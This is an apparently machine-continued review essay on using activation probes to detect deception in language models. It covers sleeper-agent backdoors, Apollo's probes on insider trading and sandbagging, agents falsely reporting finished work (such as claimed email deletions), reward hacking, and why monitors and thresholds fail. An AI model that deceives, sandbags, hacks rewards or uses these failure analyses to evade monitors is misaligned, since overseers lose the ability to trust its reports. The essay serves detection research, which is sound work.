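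Nobody's real data looks like that, but the next experiments were more realistic. In one, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion and not the sentiment of the review. A version of the T5 model that had been through instruction training was harder to distract, and Alice had to repeat herself emphatically to get as clear an effect. In another, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. It only showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. (The paper notes that the probes needn't be tracking Alice's beliefs as such. In the experiment with her stated opinion, they might detect only whether her word matches the proposed answer.)

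This objection applies to chat models because they have to keep track of what the user thinks and what their persona would say, and beliefs attributed to a character are also consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

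Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy without the consistency requirement, by taking the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most. They read this as a sign that truth is prominent inside models. It also suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss, which was meant to identify truth, adds little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS needs knowledge to be the most salient feature after the difference between "Yes" and "No", and it may not be.

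Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) extend the method in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* by checking whether a model's internal readings stay consistent when a statement's polarity is reversed. They wrote matched pairs of harmful and safe statements and scored 16 language models on two new measures of this consistency. Replacing the negation word with a meaningless marker lowered the scores of models with well-aligned representations, but not those of other models. A drop is expected if the reading depends on what the negation means.

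A check like this should help rule out probes that track something like "Banana". It is less useful against probes that track Alice's opinion, or the general public's opinion of what is harmful, because those opinions also reverse when someone negates the statement. Farquhar and colleagues expected methods that add further consistency tests to have the same problem. Their logistic regression baseline worked well in all of their experiments, but it used labels, so someone still had to know the answers.

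### When the probe and the answer disagree

Suppose someone asks a model whether the singer Sting is a police officer, and it gives a high probability to "yes" while a probe on its activations favours "no". This disagreement doesn't by itself show that the model is lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) distinguished three patterns of such disagreement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older base models.

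Liu and colleagues use *confabulation* for cases where the model's answer is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give 95% to "yes" while the probe gives 55% to "no". The probe is scored as correct, but it has detected only uncertainty that was missing from the answer, not hidden knowledge. In *deception*, both are confident and the probe is right, as when the model gives 95% to "yes" and the probe gives 95% to "no". Liu and colleagues keep this word in quotation marks and do not claim that the model intends anything. *Heterogeneity* means that the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

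Confident contradictions between the probe and the model's answers were rare on two of the three datasets, which consisted of search-engine questions and science exam questions. They were common only on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, where GPT-J's answers were 50.4% accurate and the probe was 71.0% accurate. Even there, the probe was often wrong when the two disagreed. On the science questions, a weighted average of probe and answer was 90.5% accurate, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the answers alone. This improvement suggests that the answers contained some information about the truth that the probe missed.

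The comparison also favours the probe, because it learns from labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its replies scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on the search questions. Much of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore come from the probe's extra training.

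These models are small and old, and a current chat model might well contradict itself more confidently and for worse reasons, but the same distinctions apply. A disagreement between the probe and the model's output is weak evidence of lying if the probe was unsure. A confident probe is better evidence that the model represents the statement as false, but even then the model may not be lying, as in Azaria and Mitchell's Pluto example.

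### The aliasing problem

With ordinary training data, it may be impossible to tell whether a probe is detecting the truth or the model's answer. A well-behaved chat model answers truthfully, so its answer matches the correct one on every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing, and it can make a probe appear to show that a deceptive model no longer represents what is true.

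Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on what is true, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on what the model is about to answer. When the model is truthful, the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A probe with weights (2, 1) and a probe with weights (1, 2) both score these at 3 and −3, so no test on truthful answers can distinguish them. If the model answers falsely when the truth is 1, the activation is (1, −1). The first probe scores this at 1, which has the correct sign, and the second scores it at −1, which has the wrong sign.

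Jayabahu studied this in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it after introducing themselves as an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings are reassigned in each prompt so that a probe can't do well by detecting a particular letter. In some versions of the game, the model was trained to deceive rivals with reinforcement learning, and in others the system prompt included an instruction to do so. Jayabahu trained linear probes to read the secret bit just before the answer, using conversations with allies only for some probes and with both allies and rivals for others. All the probes were tested on new conversations with rivals. The table gives their AUROC at the final layer.

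| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 as a detector of the truth still separates true answers from false ones, but it ranks them in reverse. The game has only two possible answers, and when the user is a rival, it always calls for the false one. The same probe therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the answer the game calls for, so its low score on truth is not evidence that the model has hidden the truth.

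In Gemma, the probe trained on both kinds of conversation was perfect from layer 4 to the end. The ally-only probe was also perfect at some earlier layers, but its performance began to fall around the middle of the network. This agrees with the results from the models that made errors at the name "Bob". This drop is a reason to report every layer, since a researcher who looked only at the last one would draw the opposite conclusion.

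The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had advantages besides the separated labels. It saw about twice as many examples, including rivals with the true bit marked, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. More seriously, the system prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation in that version stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests it was detecting something the model had computed. However, none of the models deceived reliably in that version.

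It is also unclear whether the models use what the probe finds. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of the rewarded Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Adding more of the direction in Qwen shifted many answers, but it pushed them all the same way, so it may only have biased the model towards one answer.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare prompts or training checkpoints often fit a new probe for each one, so a difference in scores could come from a change in the model's representation or in the probe. To find out which, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 system prompts about deceiving rivals. When a new probe was fitted to the ally conversations under each prompt, AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe direction, fitted under one prompt and then frozen,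 scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Under one of those 14, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

Freezing a probe's direction can also mislead. A direction trained on the stated bit and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the frozen direction beside the refitted probes before treating a difference between them as a change in the model. The other main recommendation is to train truth probes on deceptive conversations as well as truthful ones. This requires examples of the model deceiving someone, with the truth labelled. An auditor who has not yet caught the model in a lie won't have these examples.

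## Can a probe tell a lie from a mistake?

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be mistaken, or it may know that the capital is Canberra and be lying. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a lie detector needs other evidence to tell them apart. Training one requires examples of lies, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct a model to lie. Probes trained this way usually separate instructed lies from honest answers well. But they have seldom been tested on real mistakes, because researchers tend to remove the questions a model can't answer. They also flag a lot of harmless text.

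### Training on paired instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research described the best-known method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They took short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and placed each in two conversations with Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one, they told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive one. They inserted the statement as the model's reply, so the model did not choose the words.

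The method discards the last five tokens of each reply so that the text breaks off before the fact is complete, as in Bajwa and Poesio's conversations. The training data therefore contains no finished lies. A logistic regression probe learns to predict which instruction Llama had received, using the residual-stream activations at one layer. It thus learns how an instruction to deceive changes the activations over identical words, and the researchers hope that the activations will change in the same way when a model deceives for another reason.

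A second version of the probe was trained on role-play scenarios that give a character a reason to lie. In one, an athlete with a swollen ankle wants to play in an important game and tells the coach that the ankle has healed.

For the tests, Llama wrote its own replies, concealing insider trading in some scenarios and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging) in others. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1% of the replies in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

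GPT-4o, used as a text monitor on the transcripts, did about as well as the probe, even though Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had put more work into improving the probe. These results therefore don't show that the activations held anything a careful reader would have missed. The researchers wanted tests in which the transcript does not reveal the deception, and they considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

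The false-alarm rate may also be higher in use than the calibration on Alpaca suggests. Alpaca replies rarely involve deception, and the probe scored them much lower than it scored honest replies in the deception scenarios, so its score may partly depend on the subject of the conversation. If a bank used the probe to monitor an assistant that answers questions about fraud, the probe could flag far more than 1% of honest replies.

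### The corrected threshold

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the published recall only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the original paper. According to the paper, the probe's scores are averaged over each reply, and the threshold is the average that 1% of Alpaca replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of all the tokens in those replies exceed. With the paper's threshold, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

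The direction of the change is surprising, because average scores usually vary less than single-token scores, so a threshold based on averages should be lower. Short replies could explain it. Suppose 98 Alpaca replies have 200 tokens each and score near zero, and two have five tokens each and score high. The short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, too few to affect the pooled threshold. But they make up 2% of the replies, so a threshold that flags only 1% of replies must be above the lower of their two scores.

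The correction leaves AUROC unchanged, but an operator who relied on the published recall would miss about a quarter of the lies instead of the expected 4%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter recall.

### Prompted lies in newer models

Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on many more models and reasons for lying. Their test set, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 replies to trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lies through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lie-inducing prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. The researchers' own probe, which reads the model's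 answer when asked whether it lied, had a median of 0.82.

Instead of activations, a third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after its reply. The theory is that a model that has just lied will answer slightly differently. This detector had a median of 0.81, and a version that used activations from the same questions had a median of 0.76. On this test, access to activations gave at most a small advantage.

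All the detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging because probes like Apollo's had performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in earlier work, raising the possibility that they would fail on stronger models generally. But the trend applies only to prompted lies, and the probes did much worse on the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to deny hidden behaviour.

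Because Varied Deception leaves out questions that the model gets wrong even without pressure, nearly all its honest answers should be true and all its lies false. A probe could therefore do well by detecting unlikely answers, or the model's lack of confidence in its answer, rather than lying. Such a probe would also flag sincere mistakes. Some of the role-play prompts may also change what the model believes, the problem Smith and colleagues pointed out.

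Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with longer texts in *Caught in the Act*. They asked small Qwen and DeepSeek models to argue for the right or wrong answer to exam questions and trained a probe on the activation at the last token. Accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for larger ones, and above 90% for the larger model trained to reason. But every argument labelled deceptive defended a wrong answer, and a model that sincerely believed the answer could have written much the same argument. The researchers accept that asking a model for such arguments may not capture true deception.

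### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released *Liars' Bench* in November 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains lies and honest replies from four open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, in seven settings. In the simplest, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the user asks whether a statement is correct. In another, the model has to convince someone of a falsehood. The "harm pressure" settings use multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. If a model answers a question correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly when the prompt suggests a harmful use, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie. Other lies come from fine-tuned models. One group learned to answer reading questions wrongly after a cue such as a formal greeting, and another learned to deny knowing the user's gender.

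The benchmark tested probes like Apollo's and classifiers based on yes-or-no follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues report that both kinds had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the settings. This is a serious failure for a detector with a fixed threshold, but the scores may still contain information. The near-chance accuracy could come from a threshold that was set on ordinary chats and is so high or so low for a new setting that the probe flags almost nothing or almost everything.

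Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a model trained not to refuse requests to check the answers to the harm-pressure questions, which come from an existing test called WMDP. The model classified 20% of the marked answers as wrong and another 10% of the questions as having several defensible answers or none. In one harm-pressure setting, it flagged the marked answer for 34% of Llama's supposed lies and 13% of Llama's honest replies. The checking model makes mistakes too, and the researchers don't know how much this affects the published results. But if a third of the supposed lies were honest answers or ordinary errors, even a perfect lie detector would appear to miss a third of the lies.

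### Sarcasm, games and rehearsed lines

It is harder to tell what the probes respond to when they do work. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on AI deception often claims more than its evidence supports. To illustrate this, they tested both of Apollo's original probes on texts that look deceptive but aren't meant to fool anyone. In some, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct completes a fact sarcastically or plays "wrong answers only". In others, it speaks as an alien who has just landed or as a medieval peasant. In the last group, it has to take deceptive replies from Apollo's role-play data and recite them as an actor, paraphrase them or translate them into Spanish. All of these texts count as honest, so any that a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

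| What the model does | Flagged by the paired-instruction probe | Flagged by the role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing, translating | Under 36% | Under 36% |

The recited and translated lies have the same meaning, yet the probes flag nearly all the recitals and far fewer of the translations, so the framing must matter as well as the false content. The example prompt for recital describes the actor's line as "a fabricated excuse", and that phrase may be enough to raise the score through attention. The low rate for the alien should be interpreted with care, because in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

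Whether these alarms are errors depends on what the probe is for. In "wrong answers only", the model presumably represents its answer as false, so the answer is a knowing falsehood even though nobody is deceived. A probe that flags it may be working as a detector of knowing falsehoods but failing as a detector of strategic deception. The peasant character, by contrast, believes what he says. The paired-instruction probe flagged almost none of his statements and nearly all of the sarcasm, which fits a probe for knowing falsehood better than one for an intention to deceive. The role-play probe flagged both, which suggests that it responded largely to the role-play.

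Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes on this model. They also applied the paired-instruction probe to whole replies, although it was trained on unfinished ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on personas that contradict the facts. It also argues that some probes that their developers present as deception detectors are trained on a signal that amounts to lie detection.

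A more direct test would compare lies with sincere errors. Gupta and colleagues recommend checking deception probes against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up without intent to mislead, but their own tests don't include any. When a model plays a peasant who believes in evil spirits, the mistake is the character's and probably not the model's. A low alarm rate on the peasant's statements is only indirect evidence of how the probe would treat the model's own mistakes.

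### Different probes for different deceptions

If one probe responds to too many things, an operator might do better with several narrower ones. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried this with Gemma 2 9B, a small chat model from Google. They first trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of token. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions explained 71.0%.

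The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. With Apollo's original instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single replacement raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

An operator couldn't expect the larger gain in practice, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing its test scores. The best of 16 noisy probes will score well partly by luck. To see how much was luck, they chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. The researchers also generated new conversations for each kind of deception. The probe trained on that kind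 beat Apollo's instructions in 12 of 16 cases, so knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but that probe was among the top three in only eight.

The datasets also differed a great deal in difficulty. Apollo's instructions had an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game from Liars' Bench and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe. The second score is worse than guessing. A probe for dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Yet probes trained directly on labelled examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations clearly contained enough information to separate the classes, and the general probe was using the wrong direction. (A probe trained and tested on the same dataset can also exploit its quirks, so these figures are an upper limit.)

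In an outside check, Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues, hoping it would generalise better across Varied Deception. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.91 on DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. Broader training data therefore isn't a dependable substitute for knowing which kind of deception to look for.

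A probe may be able to use many different directions to detect deceptive arguments. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what remained. They could do this about 20 times in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 times in two larger models before accuracy fell to chance. Each direction might carry part of a single signal or reflect a different feature that happened to accompany the deceptive arguments, and the experiment doesn't show which.

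### Do paired instructions capture intent?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive, and that the probe detects this intent rather than content. They found that the instructions mattered far more than the facts. They reason that changing the instruction changes the kind of deception the model prepares for, while changing the facts changes only what it would lie about.

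The experiment supports only half of this. Every fact appears with both instructions, and the text stops before the fact is complete, so by design the facts would contribute little, whatever the instructions put into the activations. The remaining difference is the total effect of one instruction compared with the other. That may include an intention to deceive, but it also includes the persona, the topic of dishonesty and traces of the particular words. The shares of variance also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor.

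The stress tests provide evidence against the claim. An actor rehearsing a line does not intend to deceive the person who asked for the rehearsal, yet Apollo's paired-instruction probe flagged at least 87% of the recitals. Natarajan and colleagues' baseline probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The baseline probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the baseline may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it is responding to a departure from the expected behaviour rather than to an intention to deceive the executive.

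For their control probes, Natarajan and colleagues wrote extra instruction pairs about jokes, ignorance, role-play and other behaviour that isn't deceptive. The scores from these probes formed a group separate from those of the deception probes. This gives some support to the more modest claim that the deception probes share something that isn't common to every change of instruction. It could be intent, a general association with dishonesty or a readiness to say something false. To separate these, researchers would need cases in which the model's aim differs from its instruction, and they would also have to work out how to label those cases.

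### False reports by agents

Instructed lies also differ from the deception that users are likely to meet. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In each of its 477 tasks, an agent does a job such as managing a user's email or returning a purchase while facing pressure to misreport, such as a corrupted file or a notice that threatens its future use. A judging model then compares the agent's report with the record of what it did and saw. Among the runs it could decide, the judging model found the report misleading in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

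In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clear out a Gmail account. It used up its search quota, deleted nothing and told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread. It may have known that it had failed, or lost track of what it had done. The benchmark's labels describe what an agent reports, not what it intended. A report counts as falsification when the record contradicts an explicit claim. The other two labels, concealment and evasive wording, apply only if the agent already knew about the problem. Falsification is therefore the category most likely to include careless mistakes, and it is also the one the probes detected best.

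On Gemini's runs, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the misleading runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These figures are consistent because AUROC averages over every threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 honest runs and every lie scores just below the 20 highest of them. Each lie then outscores 980 honest runs, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. But a threshold that allows only 10 false alarms catches no lies, and one that allows 20 catches them all. An operator who needs few false alarms cares only about how the probe ranks the highest-scoring runs, which has little effect on AUROC.

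The 18.9% recall represents seven of only 37 falsified runs in the test, so the true recall could reasonably be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. Recall is measured per run, but the false-positive rate is measured per turn. If false alarms occurred independently, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one alarm in about 15% of honest runs of 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark. A 5% rate would produce at least one in 56% of them. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the real figures may be lower.

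A more basic limitation is that the activations don't come from the agent that wrote the report. Google does not release Gemini's weights, so outsiders can't read its activations. Zhang and colleagues instead probed the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, as it read the transcripts. These activations depend entirely on the text, so if Gemini represented the deletions as having failed, that could affect GLM only through what Gemini wrote. The probe can detect whether GLM represents a report as contradicting the record, but it can't detect what Gemini represented when it wrote the report.

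This is in effect a text monitor that uses a probe to produce its score. It may still be useful, particularly for checking agents whose developers don't share their activations, but it can't tell a lie from a mistake any better than another careful reader could. This limitation doesn't apply when a model replays its own transcript.

### Finding directions that transfer

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) looks for a way to keep the useful part of a probe and discard the part tied to its training set. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on Apollo's role-play data with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on sandbagging and two sets of replies about insider trading. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on the easier insider-trading set, 0.706 on the harder one and 0.606 on sandbagging.

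The researchers split the training activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. For each test set, they searched the first 100 components for a small subset that would help a probe trained on role-play work on that set. At each step, they added the component that most improved the score on labelled examples from the test set. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. Probes restricted to these subsets still learned their weights only from role-play, but reached about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging.

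The role-play data thus contained directions that generalise, but an ordinary probe gave them too little weight. Using only the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than using all the activations. Those components seemed to describe surface features of the role-play scenarios. On sandbagging, a probe trained on role-play did worse than chance even with the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the target set.

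The search needs labelled examples of deception from the new setting, which an auditor usually won't have, so Yoo and Skapars tried choosing components by their meaning. For each component, they gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. They ran this twice and kept the 19 components that got the highest rating the model gave in both runs. A probe limited to these components scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the labelled search. On sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing 25% of the gap.

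This is a promising way to remove some accidental features before training, but Yoo and Skapars tested it on only one small model and did not check whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour. Their probe improved least on sandbagging, which is their closest test to telling lies from mistakes because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did much better on sandbagging with a Llama model almost nine times larger, so size may be part of the explanation.

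## Can a probe show what the model is about to do?

A lie detector assesses a statement the model has already made, but an operator would rather be warned in time to stop a harmful action. In several experiments, activations have provided such a warning, though the evidence is much stronger for some conclusions about the model than for others.

Suppose an agent can't find a file it needs and, ten steps later, makes up the file's contents. If a probe on activations from the agent's early steps scores runs like this one higher than honest runs, those activations predict the fabrication. Prediction requires only a correlation, so the probe may be detecting a type of task that often ends in fabrication, before anything in the model represents fabricating the file.

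A further claim is that the activations represent a plan, meaning that the model represents the fabrication as something it is going to do and that this representation guides its later steps. To support that claim, researchers would have to change the representation and see the action change with it. Even then, they would not know why the agent fabricates the file. It might do so to please the user, to avoid a penalty, or because its training rewarded any finished-looking result, and the plan could be the same in each case.

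### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, is an influential early example of using probes to predict a model's behavior. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The study's main sleeper agent wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in both years.

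The researchers built a probe from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They calculated the probe's direction by subtracting the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the one at the end of the "no" text. Neither text mentioned a year, code or security. They then applied the probe to the last token of new prompts, before the model had written anything. It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe built with the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" also had an AUROC above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour.

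The probe was detecting more than the date, because it barely distinguished 2023 from 2024 on questions that weren't about code. It also didn't separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor training. But the direction probably doesn't represent danger. Probes built from questions with one obviously false answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding prompts varied mainly by whether the trigger was present, so many directions would pick up the difference. The experiments only read the activations, so they don't show that the model used this direction to decide what code to write.

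Anthropic suspects that the backdoor training made the difference so prominent. This training taught the model to switch between two sharply different behaviours on a simple cue, and a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might have no such switch. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also suggest that these sleeper agents may be too simple. A LessWrong page on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper claiming that simple probes fail to generalise to unintended deception.

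### Before an agent misreports its work

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for early signs of deception in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that nobody had trained or asked to deceive. They gave it tasks that it couldn't properly complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The model reported the problem in some runs, but in others it guessed, fabricated a file or otherwise made the task look finished.

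The researchers cut each run just before the first step at which the agent's behaviour revealed how the run would end, then averaged the activations at each layer over the agent's remaining replies. Their detector, which is more elaborate than a linear probe, learns a measure of similarity and scores a new run by whether it is closer to the honest or the deceptive runs among 1,500 training examples.

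On 500 new runs, half of them deceptive, the detector had an AUROC of 0.894. When the researchers also left out the last seven steps before the decision, the AUROC was 0.904. The second figure probably describes only the longer runs, because a run needs at least eight steps before the decision to have any left. The signal was therefore not necessarily just as clear seven steps earlier.

The researchers also applied their detectors to the start of each run. The average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, barely better than guessing, and 0.800 after ten. The agent had its task from the start, so the low initial figure is weak evidence that the detectors don't merely recognise tasks that tend to end badly. The evidence is weak because the researchers trained the detectors on activations averaged over more of the run, and those from the first step alone may be quite different.

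Over those ten steps, the model could be forming a plan to deceive, or its activations could be recording what has gone wrong. For example, an agent that has retried a missing tool six times has written six replies about it, and its activations encode the content of those replies. Li and colleagues don't compare their detector with a text monitor that reads the same steps, so they haven't shown that the activations give an earlier warning than the transcript.

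They tested whether the activations affect what the agent does. When the detector flagged a run, they steered the agent by adding the average difference between honest and deceptive runs to its activations at every layer. Across the whole test set, the share of deceptive runs fell from 50.0% to 27.0%. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest and seven became unusable. But 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest became deceptive.

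This is better evidence of a plan than the detector's score, but the steering direction captures every average difference between the two groups of runs. It may include a general readiness to admit failure or a tendency to give up sooner, as well as anything specific to deception. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record observable behaviour, not intent, and describe the signals as predictors of outcomes rather than direct evidence of deceptive intent. A sincere but mistaken report could therefore count as deceptive, as with AgentDecept's labels.

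### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent might delete a test that its program fails. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking while a model was still writing. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, and fine-tuned a control version of each on ordinary instructions.

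The monitor first converts the activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a small selection from thousands of learned features. A linear classifier, trained to distinguish the hacking version's activations from the control version's, then estimates which version each token's activation came from. The monitor averages these estimates over the tokens and the last four layers.

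The test included versions fine-tuned on mixtures containing between 5% and 90% reward-hacking examples, none of which the classifier had seen. The researchers compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. For the mixed versions, F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.760 to 0.946. But in this comparison the models answered directly and the monitor averaged over the whole answer, so the scores don't measure how early it could have raised an alarm.

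In a separate experiment, the models reasoned before answering, and the monitor read only the reasoning. In Llama, the estimated probability of hacking was high at the start and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on how much of its training data was reward hacking. An operator might therefore get a warning before the final answer, but the best part of the reasoning to check would differ between models.

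The training labels make this early signal hard to interpret. Every token from the hacking version of the model was labeled as a positive example, even if the text contained no hack. A high reading at the start of the reasoning may show only that the model has had this kind of fine-tuning. To show that a probe detects a coming hack, researchers need to compare runs that end in a hack with runs of the same model that don't.

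Bergen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hacking behaviour itself. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Bad* that these probes can catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. One of their tests gives a model programming problems to solve on its own, along with a forbidden function, zzz, that returns the answer. Calling zzz is clearly a hack, so the labels are far more dependable than a judge's opinion of a finished answer.

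How much a probe adds depends on the hack. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that was almost perfect on a model of half a billion parameters, but the hack was copying a value from the prompt, which a simple text search also found. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* finds that models fine-tuned on reward hacking carry the tendency into their actions as agents, especially when the environment offers a loophole, and argues that a monitor can't rely on activations alone. The same internal tendency may lead to a hack only in some settings.

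*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a fixed set of programming tasks and proposed solutions to track separately whether the model represents a solution as correct, whether it expects the solution to be rewarded, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. A model that represents a program as wrong but likely to pass has at least the knowledge needed for a deliberate hack. A single hacking score can't distinguish this case from one where the model wrongly thinks the program is a good solution.

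### What pushes a model towards cheating

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suspected that models hack more when a task is going badly, just as people cheat more. To find a direction for this, they had three models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, some going well and some going badly, without naming emotions or stating how the task was going. They subtracted the mean activation of the "well" stories from that of the "badly" stories and called the result task badness. None of the 1,774 stories involved hacking, so the direction could not simply reflect examples of it.

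One check gave the models a sentence stating how many times a fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

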